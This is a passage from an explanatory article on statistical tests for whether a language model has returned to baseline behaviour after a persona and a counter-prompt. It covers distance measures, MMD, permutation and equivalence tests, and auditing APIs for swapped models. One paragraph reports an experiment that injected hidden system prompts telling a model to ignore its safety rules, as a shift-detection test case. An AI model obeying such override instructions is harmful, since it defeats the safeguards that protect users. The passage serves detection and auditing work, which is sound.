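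If the last cell were 60 percent, the recovered arm would match the ordinary baseline exactly and pass the main test. But the captain would still be adding 12 points compared with the neutral conversation that included the counter-prompt, and the counter-prompt would just happen to cancel them. If the counter-prompt's effect wore off first, the captain's effect would return.

The counter-prompt's specific effect on the exposure is the change it makes after the captain conversation minus the change it makes after the neutral one. In the table, this is (50 − 92) − (48 − 60) = −30 points, which reverses 30 of the 32 points of induced shift. This calculation uses four noisy averages instead of two. If the noise is similar and independent in each, the standard error is √2 times as large, and the tester needs twice as many prompts for the same precision.

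Shnaidman's experiments with the insistent user provide real data for all four cells. Each figure is the average probability of the answer the user pushed for, taken over all fourteen combinations of model and question set.

| | No reset | Reset |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Pressure | 84.6% | 40.4% |

The reset had almost no effect on an unexposed model, so the residue is about 30 points whichever baseline is used. But another counter-prompt, Ding and colleagues' anchor, raised the scores even of a model that had not drifted. Their main comparison has only three conditions (filler, session, and session with anchor). A fourth, with the anchor after filler, would have shown directly how much of the improvement was unrelated to the session.

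The cells without a counter-prompt need another message in its place, or the conversations will differ in length and in how recently the user changed the subject. "Thanks, I have another question" would work, as long as it gives the model no reason to leave the role or return to it. The tester should let the model reply to this message, as it does to the counter-prompt.

### Filler or a real conversation?

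The simplest way to match length is to fill the context with meaningless text, which contains no persona and is easy to produce at any length. Ding and colleagues did this, although they describe their filler as imitation Latin in one place and as neutral natural prose in another.

Filler lacks nearly everything else that a conversation has, including the model's own replies to a user. A difference between a captain conversation and filler could therefore come from having any conversation at all. This may partly explain the gap that Ding and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 after a single turn, since very little could have accumulated by then.

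An ordinary conversation is a better match, but its subject matters. Lu and colleagues tracked models' internal activity and found that the models stayed close to the assistant persona while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even without being given a role to play. A baseline built from conversations that cause drift would hide a real residue or make it look as if there were one when there wasn't.

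Ordinary conversation can also change a model's behaviour. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, over long task-based dialogues, models with and without a persona scored more alike on an instruction-following test because the models without a persona got worse. A tester who took the baseline from an empty context would have missed this decline.

Supposedly neutral messages can also have some of the counter-prompt's effect. Shnaidman's neutral history consists of reminders to be factual, which may be why it ended slightly below the baseline. In the conversations that only mentioned the wrong answer, the assistant gave a scripted reply that it would answer from factual knowledge alone. The conversations with an insistent user had no such reply, which could explain part of the difference between the effects of mentioning an answer and arguing for it.

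A good control for the captain conversation would reuse the user's messages, without the captain prompt or any words that address the model as a captain. The model would then answer as itself the same questions about storms and harbours. Both conversations would be about the sea, so any remaining difference would come from having played the role. Comparing this control with a second one, about cooking or spreadsheets, would show how much of the sea talk comes from the topic alone.

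## How can the distance between two sets of responses be measured?

How to measure the distance depends on the kind of response. If there are only a few possible answers, the tester can compare how often each one occurs. If the replies are free text, hardly any two are identical, so the tester has to compare how similar they are within each set and between the two sets. If a grader scores the responses, the tester can simply subtract one average score from the other, but this can miss a large change.

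### What an average score misses

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, edited the weights of six models to make personas such as a rude one hard to bring out. A grading model rated each reply from 0 (no sign of the persona) to 4 (the persona dominates), and they averaged the ratings. One editing method scored 73.7 out of 100 for making Llama-3.1-8B forget the rude persona, but it also wrecked the model's writing, which scored 1.1 out of 100 for quality. The average didn't reflect this because it left out replies that the grader couldn't assess. Li and colleagues call such scores misleading and rate text quality separately.

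Averages can also hide a change in behaviour when every reply is readable, because high and low scores cancel out. If a grader rates how nautical each reply sounds from 1 to 5, the average is 3 whether every reply scores 3 or half score 1 and half score 5. To detect a change from one to the other, the tester has to compare the whole distribution of scores.

### Answers that fall into categories

Suppose the tester asks many times, "Have you ever been to sea?", and sorts the replies into three categories.

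| Reply | Baseline (P) | Recovered (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as an AI | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Avoids the question | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claims to have sailed | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

The total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no category in common. Here it is ½ × (0.08 + 0 + 0.08), or 0.08. This means that 8 percent of the replies in one arm would have to change category for the arms to match. The share of replies in any combination of these categories can differ between the arms by at most 8 percentage points.

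The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares ratios instead of differences:

D(Q‖P) = Σᵢ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ / Pᵢ)

This measure is about 0.085 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the recovered arm relative to the baseline. The claims to have sailed add 0.161 because they have become five times as common, and the drop in AI answers subtracts 0.076. The measure therefore gives a lot of weight to answers that were rare at baseline, which is useful if even a few persona claims would do harm.

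Swapping the arms changes the divergence, in this case to 0.052. The divergence is also infinite if the recovered arm contains an answer that never occurred at baseline, which can easily happen in a small sample. Adding 0.5 to every count is a common way to prevent infinite values.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence solves both problems by comparing each arm with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

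For the example it is about 0.015 nats, and it cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The three measures give 0.08, 0.085 and 0.015 for the same pair of distributions, so a distance is hard to interpret unless the measure is named.

Estimated distances are also too large on average when the samples are small. If the tester collected two sets of 100 baseline replies to this question, the total variation distance between them would average about 0.04, although the true distance is zero. A baseline replicate shows how large this effect is.

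The tester can check for a difference with Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the counts in each arm with those expected if both arms had the same distribution. If the replies match the table's percentages exactly, the p-value is 0.058 with 100 replies per arm and about 0.00001 with 400. The distance is 0.08 in both cases, but the larger sample gives stronger evidence that the arms differ.

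### Scores with an order

Total variation ignores the order of the categories, so a change from 3 to 4 counts as much as a change from 3 to 5. The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. It is the smallest average number of points by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale from 1 to 5 it is

W(P, Q) = Σₛ |F(s) − G(s)|, for s from 1 to 4

where F(s) and G(s) are the shares of replies in each arm that score s or less.

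| Baseline scores | Recovered scores | Difference in averages | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 | All 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 3 | Half 1, half 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All 3 | 90% at 3, 10% at 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Of the three measures, only the Wasserstein distance ranks the second row as the biggest change. But it assumes that each step on the scale is equally large, which may not be true of a grader's rubric.

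### Why these measures fail on free text

If a tester treats every distinct reply as its own category and all the replies are different, each category contains one reply from one set and none from the other. The estimated total variation distance is then exactly 1, even if both sets came from the same unchanged model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found the same problem when they compared tests for detecting whether a company serves an altered version of the language model it advertises. Tests that relied on exact matches between replies rapidly lost power once replies were longer than about five tokens.

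Sorting free text into categories avoids the problem, but a grader can only count what the categories cover. The alternative is to measure how similar the replies are.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two replies. If both arms have the same distribution, a baseline reply should on average be as similar to a recovered reply as to another baseline reply. The squared MMD measures how far this is from being true:

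MMD² = E[k(b, b′)] + E[k(r, r′)] − 2 E[k(b, r)]

Here b and b′ are independent replies from the baseline arm, r and r′ are independent replies from the recovered arm, and E is the average over all such pairs. The first two terms measure similarity within each arm, and the third measures similarity between the arms.

To estimate it, the tester replaces each expected value with the average over the pairs collected. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the version usually preferred, which leaves out the pairing of each reply with itself. A reply is always perfectly similar to itself, so including these pairs would make each arm look more uniform than it is. Without them, the estimate is right on average, but it can be slightly below zero when the arms are alike.

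Gao and colleagues' main kernel comes from the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ. The kernel measures similarity as the fraction of positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose two baseline replies are "a warm coat" and "a rain coat", and two recovered replies are "my sea chest" and "my sea coat". If each word is one token, the replies within each arm match in two of three positions, a similarity of 0.67. Of the four pairs across the arms, two match in one position and two don't match, so the average similarity is 0.17. The estimated MMD² is 0.67 + 0.67 − 2 × 0.17, or 1.

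### The permutation test

To find out whether an MMD² of 1 is large, the tester can shuffle the replies between the arms and recalculate it. If the arms have the same distribution, the labels "baseline" and "recovered" are arbitrary, and the real labels should not give an unusually large MMD². Four replies can be divided into two pairs in three ways.

| First pair | Second pair | Similarity within the pairs | Similarity between them | MMD² |
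|---|---|---|---|---|
| a warm coat, a rain coat | my sea chest, my sea coat | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| a warm coat, my sea chest | a rain coat, my sea coat | 0 and 0.33 | 0.42 | −0.5 |
| a warm coat, my sea coat | a rain coat, my sea chest | 0.33 and 0 | 0.42 | −0.5 |

The real division gives the largest value, but it would do so by chance one time in three, so the p-value is 0.33. Four replies can't give a lower one. With ten replies in each arm there are 184,756 ways to assign the labels, so the tester tries a random selection of them:

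1. For each prompt, calculate MMD² from the baseline and recovered replies to that prompt, then average the results over all prompts.
2. Pool the two arms' replies to each prompt and assign the labels again at random, keeping the number in each arm the same.
3. Recalculate the average MMD² with the new labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 999 times.
5. Add 1 to the number of shuffles that gave a value at least as large as the real one, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

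The shuffles reuse replies already collected, so they require no further requests to the model. If several replies come from copies of the same conversation, the tester should keep them together in each shuffle, because they share that conversation's peculiarities.

Gao and colleagues likewise compare only replies to the same prompt, by setting the similarity of any other pair to zero. One reason is that a reply about tax returns and a reply about boats will differ in any model. The restriction can also reveal changes that cancel out across prompts, such as refusals that move from questions about drug doses to questions about boats. Pooling all the replies could hide such a change.

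As with any significance test, a large p-value doesn't show that the arms match. To show that the distance is small, you need an equivalence test, which *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) covers.

### How well the Hamming kernel works

Gao and colleagues asked five open models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages, with up to 50 tokens per reply. They compared each original model with versions that stored its weights at lower precision, and with one that hid a statistical watermark in its word choices. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4 percent, the highest of the five tests compared.

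Results varied widely around the median. The test almost always detected 8-bit weights in Llama-3 70B, but it detected them only 8 percent of the time in Llama-3.1 8B, barely above its 5 percent false-alarm rate. It was also poor at distinguishing 16-bit weights (half precision) from the original 32-bit ones. Other tests could detect that change reliably with enough replies, so the Hamming kernel largely failed to capture a real difference.

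They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Because services commonly run models at half precision (16-bit), they flagged a service only if its replies differed from those of both the 16-bit and the 32-bit versions. They flagged 11. The size of the distance was also informative. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the original, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. A tester can similarly compare the recovered arm's distance from the baseline with the exposed arm's, but still has to decide separately how large a distance to tolerate.

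The kernel's main weakness is that it depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose half the baseline replies are "warm coat" and half are "rain hat", while half the recovered replies are "warm hat" and half are "rain coat". The two sets share no replies, yet the true MMD² is exactly zero because each word occurs equally often at its position in both sets. Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel that counts shared sequences of every length. It can in principle detect any difference, but it needed more replies and was very slow to compute.

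Small changes in formatting can have the opposite effect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the Hamming test rejected one service's version of Mistral-7B every time. The service had left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. Restoring the space reduced the rejection rate to 21 percent. A recovered model that began each answer with "Sure," would cause the same problem.

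### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues' own test uses the probabilities that a reference model assigns to each token. For a test of recovery, the reference would be the same model in the baseline context. The tester collects one recovered reply and, say, 100 baseline replies to each prompt, and gives every reply a score called the log-rank. To calculate it, the tester ranks the possible next tokens at each position from most to least likely, finds the rank of the token in the reply, and averages the logarithms of these ranks. A reply whose three tokens ranked first, first and third would score (ln 1 + ln 1 + ln 3)/3, or about 0.37.

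The tester then calculates the share of the 100 baseline replies that score lower than the recovered one, breaking ties at random. If the arms have the same distribution, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the captain's vocabulary lingers, recovered replies will contain tokens that are unlikely at baseline, and the shares will cluster near 1. If recovered replies are more conventional than baseline ones, the shares will cluster near 0. The Cramér–von Mises test, which measures how far a set of numbers departs from an even spread, detects either pattern.

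One of their experiments resembles the captain case. They added hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, varied the share of requests that included the prompt from 0% to 100%, and averaged each test's power over that range. The rank test's average power ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 across six combinations of model and prompt, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the Hamming test.

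The comparison isn't quite even. Both tests sent 100 requests to the model under suspicion, but the rank test used 100 prompts, with 100 reference replies to each, while the Hamming test used ten prompts, with ten samples for each. A simpler test on the same data as the rank test also beat the Hamming test in all six combinations, so much of the rank test's advantage probably comes from its data or the log-rank score.

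The rank test works only if the tester can read the model's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. It also can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. For example, if a model switched from one sentence to another that was equally predictable at baseline, the log-rank would not change.

### Shorter tests

Other researchers have tried to detect changes from much shorter outputs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities for a single output token after a single prompt, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also focuses on the first output token. The first method is based on the idea that fine-tuning or compression usually alters all of a model's weights, so almost any token should reveal the change. This reasoning doesn't apply to a persona the model adopts in conversation, which doesn't change the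 weights and may affect answers about boats but not the first word of an answer about tax.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims*, asked models to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. They compared the choices with a chi-squared test for each of five questions, then combined the five p-values:

T = (1/5) Σⱼ tan(π(½ − pⱼ))

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

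This method, the Cauchy combination test, can give a small combined p-value even when only one question shows a strong result. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the others have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005. With 50 answers to each question, the test could distinguish nearly all pairs of 16 current models.

The test also reacted to changes of context. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model, GPT-6 Sol, but gave it a persona, a long neutral text or an instruction to favour certain options, the test rejected the match in every run. For some models, even minor changes such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit often led to rejection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive, and passed at least 69 percent of the time after each minor change. A tester who used such questions after a counter-prompt would probably detect a difference, but a new preference among colours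 is weak evidence of whether the captain persona remains.

### Similarity in meaning

"Bring a raincoat" and "You should pack something waterproof" give nearly the same advice but share almost no tokens. To treat them as similar, a tester can use an embedding, a list of numbers that another model produces to represent a text's meaning. A common kernel for two embeddings u and v is the Gaussian one:

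k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the embeddings, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes the usual choice for σ, the median distance between all pairs of texts. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the embeddings have the same distribution in both arms. But the replies may still differ in ways that the embedding doesn't represent. For example, an embedding may place "I have sailed" close to "I have never sailed" because the topic is the same.

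Rauba and colleagues use embeddings to measure the similarities between pairs of baseline replies and between baseline replies and new ones, then calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of similarities. They tested this on a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a comedian", using eight roles and nine models. Telling GPT-4 to act as a comedian changed its answers detectably, but none of the four medical roles did.

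Of the 72 combinations, 18 were significant at the 0.05 level, whereas about four would be expected by chance. Even the non-significant divergences were well above zero, at 0.20 to 0.25 for the medical roles in GPT-4. A tester who saw only a divergence of 0.22 might mistake it for a lasting effect, although it is within the ordinary range for this measure and sample size.

This method can miss a change that MMD would detect, because it never compares the recovered replies with each other. Suppose half the baseline replies recommend a raincoat and half an umbrella, and all the recovered replies recommend a raincoat. Two baseline replies agree half the time, and so do a baseline reply and a recovered reply, so the two sets of similarities look the same. MMD also includes the similarity among the recovered replies. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, that similarity is 1, up from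 0.5 among the baseline replies, and MMD² is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

### Training a classifier to tell the arms apart

A tester can also train a classifier to guess which arm a reply came from, using some of the replies for training and measuring its accuracy on the rest. If the arms have the same distribution, the classifier can't beat 50 percent except by luck. Prompts and conversations used for training should not appear in the final check, or the classifier might succeed by memorising them.

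Its accuracy also gives a lower limit on the total variation distance. With equal numbers of replies from both arms, the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV), so a classifier with a true accuracy a shows that

TV ≥ 2a − 1

For example, 116 correct guesses out of 200 is an accuracy of 58 percent. The probability of doing at least this well by chance is about 0.014, and the estimated lower limit on the total variation distance is 0.16. Such a limit can be estimated for free text, where a direct estimate of the distance is useless.

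An accuracy of 50 percent is weaker evidence, because the arms may match, or the classifier may be too simple or have had too few examples. Zhu and colleagues say that earlier work with text classifiers needed a prohibitive number of requests, and they cite another study that found this approach failed to identify models with compressed weights.

### Leftover persona or overshoot?

A distance is never negative, though a noisy estimate of it can be, so it doesn't show whether the recovered arm is still partly in character or has moved to the other side of the baseline. Comparing the recovered arm with the exposed arm as well shows the direction.

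For categorical answers, Miao and colleagues' method for another problem is useful. They estimate what share of requests a company secretly passes to a cheaper model, by treating its answers as a mixture of two known distributions. In a test of recovery, the mixture would be

(1 − w) × baseline + w × exposed

and the tester would look for the w that makes the recovered answers most likely. Suppose that in the exposed arm 10 percent of replies answer as an AI, 10 percent avoid the question and 80 percent claim to have sailed. The recovered arm, with 82, 8 and 10 percent, then fits a w of about 0.1. The answers look as if the captain had given one in ten of them. Because w has to lie between 0 and 1, this estimate can't show an overshoot.

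A kernel can. If k̄(R, E) is the average similarity between recovered and exposed replies to the same prompt, and the other terms follow the same pattern, then the quantity

[k̄(R, E) − k̄(R, B) − k̄(B, E) + k̄(B, B)] / MMD²(E, B)

is 1 if the recovered arm matches the exposed arm, 0 if it matches the baseline, and negative if it has moved in the opposite direction. It is the retained fraction for whole replies, as the kernel represents them. It can also be 0 when the recovered arm has changed in some unrelated way, so the tester needs MMD²(R, B) as well.

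### Style and length

A detectable distance may have nothing to do with the persona. Gao and colleagues' kernel pads short replies with a token so that all have the same length. If every baseline reply has 50 tokens and every recovered reply has 30, the padding alone adds at least 0.4 to MMD², out of a maximum of 2. A classifier could reach 100 percent accuracy using only the fact that recovered replies begin with "Understood". In both cases the model might have dropped the captain completely and only become briefer or more polite after being given an instruction.

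The distance between two sets of responses can be large even when the model does its job about equally well in both. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance between two versions of a model and the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). Some pairs of versions were far apart even though both versions solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems, because they failed in different ways.

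The tester can remove a fixed opening phrase, cut all replies to the same length, and calculate the distance again. If the distance disappears, the phrase or the length was probably responsible. But these steps can also remove the effect the tester is looking for, because style can be part of a persona, such as a captain who speaks in short, clipped sentences. A grader with a clear definition of the persona can ignore only the features that the definition excludes. Li and colleagues state in their description of each persona what doesn't count as evidence of it, including long-windedness and directness.

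The table shows which measure suits which kind of response.

| Measure | Kind of response | Shift it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | Scores | A general rise or fall | Changes that cancel out |
| Total variation | Categories | Any change in how common the answers are | How far apart the categories are |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Categories that all occur at baseline | Especially a rise in rare answers | Changes within a category |
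| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Categories, including new ones | Any change in how common the answers are | Changes within a category |
| Wasserstein distance | Ordered scores | How far the scores have moved | Anything the score doesn't cover |
| MMD with the Hamming kernel | Free text | Different tokens at the same positions | New combinations of the same tokens |
| MMD with embeddings | Free text | Changes in topic or meaning | Details the embedding doesn't represent |
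| Rank-based uniformity test | Free text, if baseline token probabilities are available | Replies that are unusually likely or unlikely at baseline | A switch between equally predictable replies |
| Classifier | Free text, with many replies | Any pattern it can learn | Patterns too subtle for its design or training data |

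## Can a test show that two response distributions are close enough?

A test can show that two response distributions are close, but only under a particular distance. A few hundred prompts may be enough with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar replies are within each arm with how similar they are between arms. Total variation distance covers every possible difference, but testing it on free text could take more replies than anyone can collect, unless the tester can read the model's probabilities.

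As in TOST, the null hypothesis is that the arms are too far apart. If D is the true distance between the baseline and recovered arms and m is the equivalence margin, the hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: D ≥ m
- Alternative: D < m

One test is enough here, because a distance can't be negative.

### Why shuffling the labels doesn't work

The permutation test shuffles replies between the arms to find how large a distance chance alone would produce. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, explain why this doesn't work for a null hypothesis with a margin. Shuffling is valid only if the replies are interchangeable, which they are when both arms have the same distribution. If the arms are a margin apart, shuffling still simulates arms with no difference between them.

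If the tester declared two arms close whenever the observed distance was smaller than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, identical arms would pass only 5 percent of the time, because their real labels are no different from any other shuffle. Adding the margin to every shuffled distance would instead let too many models pass. The squared MMD varies more by chance when the arms differ than when they match, so the shuffled distances would vary too little.

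The tester needs simulated data from two arms that are exactly one margin apart. Bastian, Dette and Koletzko (2023), in *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions*, show how to produce it when the replies fall into categories:

1. Calculate the observed distance between the two arms.
2. Among all pairs of distributions exactly one margin apart, find the pair that makes the observed counts most likely.
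3. Simulate both arms from that pair many times, and calculate the distance each time.
4. Declare equivalence if the observed distance is smaller than 95 percent of the simulated ones.

The distance can be the largest difference in any one category or the sum of the absolute differences. The sum is twice the total variation distance, so a margin chosen for total variation distance has to be doubled. The method assumes that replies are independent, samples are large and every category can occur in both arms. When some categories are equally common in both arms, the test can be slightly too strict.

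### An upper bound on the distance

For free text, nobody can search through all pairs of distributions a margin apart. The tester can instead calculate a one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the distance, and declare closeness if it is below the margin:

upper bound = estimated distance + 1.645 × standard error

Suppose the estimated MMD² is 0.004 and its standard error is 0.003. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is 0.004 + 1.645 × 0.003, or about 0.0089. The model passes with a margin of 0.010 and fails with one of 0.008. The estimate is only half of 0.008, so the failure shows only that the study was too imprecise for the stricter margin.

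The margin must be on the same scale as the estimate. Gao and colleagues use "MMD" for the squared distance, while other papers use it for the square root. A margin of 0.010 on the squared scale is equivalent to 0.1 on the unsquared scale.

The standard error should reflect the choice of prompts, and the tester can estimate it by resampling them:

1. Calculate MMD² separately for each prompt, without pairing any reply with itself.
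2. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the probe set, and average their values.
3. Repeat step 2 several thousand times. The standard deviation of the averages is the standard error.

With 400 prompts whose values have a standard deviation of 0.06, the standard error of the mean is about 0.06/√400, or 0.003. If the true distance is 0.004, the tester would need about 1,400 such prompts for an 80 percent chance of showing that the distance is below the margin of 0.008.

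Here the simple formula gives the same answer as resampling, but resampling also works when prompts come in groups, such as paraphrases of one question or probes that follow the same captain conversation. In that case, the tester draws whole groups. Drawing individual replies with replacement would make the distance too large, because some replies would be paired with copies of themselves.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, resamples pairs of items in this way. Instead of choosing a margin, it reports the smallest one its data support, which would be 0.0089 in the example above. Readers can compare this figure with their own margin, but a tester who chooses a margin of 0.010 after seeing 0.0089 hasn't tested anything, because they already knew the result would pass.

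### When the arms nearly coincide

The factor of 1.645 assumes that the estimate's errors follow a normal distribution, which isn't always true. A very simple kernel shows why. Suppose two replies have a similarity of 1 if both contain nautical language or neither does, and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then 2d², where d is the difference between the arms' shares of nautical replies. If the tester's estimate of d is off by e, its square is off by

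(d + e)² − d² = 2de + e²

When d is large compared with e, the first term dominates, and the error is roughly normal because e is. When the arms coincide, d is zero and only e² remains, whose distribution is skewed. Liu and Gandy describe the same change in distribution for MMD in general in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*.

When the margin is small, the bound is therefore unreliable for distances near the margin, where the test has to separate passes from failures. Its standard error is also estimated from the data and shrinks as the observed difference approaches zero, so an estimate that is too low by chance also looks too precise. The table shows how often a model passes as a result when its true distance is exactly at the margin. The shares of nautical replies are 7.5 and 12.5 percent, so d is 5 points and the margin on MMD² is 0.005.

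| Replies per arm | Wrongly declared close |
|---|---|
| 100 | 25% |
| 400 | 17% |
| 1,600 | 10% |
| 6,400 | 7% |

TOST on the two shares would go wrong at most about 5 percent of the time.

Liu and Gandy found similar errors when they simulated tests based on the normal approximation, and again when they compared sets of handwritten digits. They propose a safer test that works with the unsquared MMD. The true distance between the arms can't be more than the observed distance plus the distance of each sample from the distribution it came from:

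MMD(B, R) ≤ MMD(B̂, R̂) + MMD(B̂, B) + MMD(R̂, R)

B̂ and R̂ are the collected samples. The test repeatedly gives the replies random weights to estimate a value that the sum of the last two terms exceeds only 5 percent of the time. If the observed distance plus this value is below the margin, the test counts the arms as close.

In their simulations, this test kept false passes under control even with moderate samples, but it passed fewer of the pairs that really were close. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If two replies from the same arm have an average similarity of 0.3 and there are 400 replies per arm, each sample is typically about 0.04 from its own distribution, and two samples from identical arms are about 0.06 apart. Adding the 0.04 for each sample to the 0.06 between them gives 0.14, or 0.02 when squared, so even a perfectly recovered model would usually fail a test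 with a squared margin of 0.010.

Both tests assume independent replies. Their 5 percent limit also holds only when the samples are large enough, and the size needed depends on the distributions.

Averaging over prompts avoids most of the trouble. An average of several hundred independent values is roughly normal even if the two arms have the same distribution on every prompt. With only twenty prompts, the problem can return. It is also essential to exclude comparisons of a reply with itself. At ten replies per prompt and an average similarity of 0.3, these self-comparisons would add 0.14 to MMD², fourteen times the margin in the example.

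### What a small MMD can hide

Suppose the baseline and recovered models each choose from 1,000 equally likely sentences, with no sentence in common. If the kernel counts only identical replies as similar, MMD² is 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 − 0, or 0.002. The recovered model would pass a margin of 0.010 even though it never gives a reply that the baseline would give. Gao and colleagues tried this kernel. In theory it can detect any difference, since the distance is zero only if the distributions are identical, but a large difference can still produce a small distance. A kernel based on meaning would detect the change better if the new sentences were all about one topic, such as the sea.

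Zhou and colleagues noticed a related problem in simulations. Pairs of distributions with the same MMD were easier to tell apart when the items within each distribution were more alike. They therefore subtract each distribution's average internal similarity from 4 and divide MMD² by the result (for a kernel with a maximum of 1). An MMD² of 0.010 becomes 0.0029 if both similarities are 0.3, and 0.0045 if both are 0.9. This correction is modest, and it wouldn't help with the thousand sentences, where the corrected distance is only 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

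### How many replies would total variation take?

Total variation gives those two sets of sentences the maximum distance of 1, but it is much harder to estimate. Computer scientists have studied a version of the problem called tolerant testing, which involves deciding from samples whether two distributions are at most ε₁ apart or at least ε₂ apart.

Testing whether two distributions are within ε₁ of each other or at least ε₂ apart takes a number of samples that grows like n/log n, where n is the number of possible outcomes and ε₁ is half of ε₂. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) credits this result to Valiant and Valiant. Distinguishing identical distributions from distant ones (ε₁ = 0) takes only about √n samples when one distribution is known, or n^(2/3) when the tester has samples from both. The next table leaves out constants and the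 effect of ε₂, so it shows only how the requirements grow with n.

| Possible replies (n) | Distant or identical? (n^(2/3)) | Distant or close? (n/log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 145 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 72,000 |
| 10^250 (fifty tokens) | 10^167 | 10^247 |

Canonne and colleagues worked out the cases in between. Apart from a logarithmic factor, tolerance adds a number of samples proportional to

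n × max(ρ, ρ²), where ρ = ε₁/ε₂²

Setting ε₁ to zero reduces the number of samples needed, but the resulting test has no guarantee for arms that are close but not identical. A counter-prompt will hardly ever produce identical arms, so someone testing counter-prompts still needs the larger sample.

Gao and colleagues often detected altered models with 250 replies, even though detecting a difference in free text looks impossible by these figures. The theory covers the worst case, in which the difference is scattered over so many replies that no simple feature reveals it. A tester can show that two arms differ by finding one feature that differs, but showing that they are close in total variation requires ruling out scattered differences as well.

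Showing that two response distributions are close is feasible when a model nearly always gives the same answer. *Active Neural Matter* (2026) makes 64 calls per condition and uses how often each condition produces a reference answer to bound the total variation distance between them. If both conditions give that answer at least 92 percent of the time, the distance is at most 0.08, whatever the other replies are. The method suits questions such as "What is 7 times 8?", but when answers vary, it can be inconclusive even if the two samples are identical.

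Sorting replies into categories also makes n small. *GenOS* (2026), on AI-written code, gives a sample size that guarantees an error of at most τ in the estimated total variation distance, with probability at least 1 − δ. For one pair of arms and k categories it is

N = (k² / 2τ²) × ln(4k/δ)

With three categories, an error of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, each arm needs about 9,900 replies. The number is high because the guarantee holds for any distribution and any sample size. Bastian and colleagues' test would typically need far fewer replies, but it relies on large-sample approximations.

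A tester that can only draw plain samples often needs exponentially many, as *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025) notes, so theorists have also studied testers with more access. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) estimates the distance between a known and an unknown distribution over L-bit strings with roughly L² samples, if the tester can fix some bits and sample the rest.

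Someone with an open model can do better still, because the software can calculate the probability of any reply in both contexts. The total variation distance for a prompt is the average, over baseline replies y, of

max(0, 1 − P_R(y) / P_B(y))

where P_B and P_R are the probabilities of the reply in the baseline and recovered contexts. A reply that is a quarter less likely after the counter-prompt contributes 0.25, and one that has become more likely contributes nothing. Every contribution is between 0 and 1, so one reply to each of 400 independent prompts gives a standard error of at most 0.025 however many replies are possible.

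A recovered model could still be far from its baseline in total variation, even if no reader would notice a difference, because small changes in token probabilities compound over a long reply. If each of fifty tokens becomes 2 percent less likely, the whole reply becomes 64 percent less likely. A strict margin on total variation is therefore probably too demanding for long replies.

### Tests for a relevant difference

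Some tests, such as Shi and colleagues' test of circuits, have as their null hypothesis that the distance is within a tolerance. These tests can show that a counter-prompt has failed, but not that it has worked. *Testing relevant hypotheses in functional time series via self-normalization* (2018) calls this a null hypothesis of "no relevant difference".

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for whether a model's behaviour has changed by more than a set tolerance. The test gives the same prompts to two versions of a model and scores the replies, for example for toxicity. It trains a small neural network on earlier scores to tell the versions apart, then uses the network to bet on the next batch. The stake starts at 1 and grows when the bets succeed, but the tolerance reduces every payout. If the true distance between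 the versions is within the tolerance, the stake will reach 20 at most 5 percent of the time, however long the test runs. The tester can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, which is evidence that the distance exceeds the tolerance.

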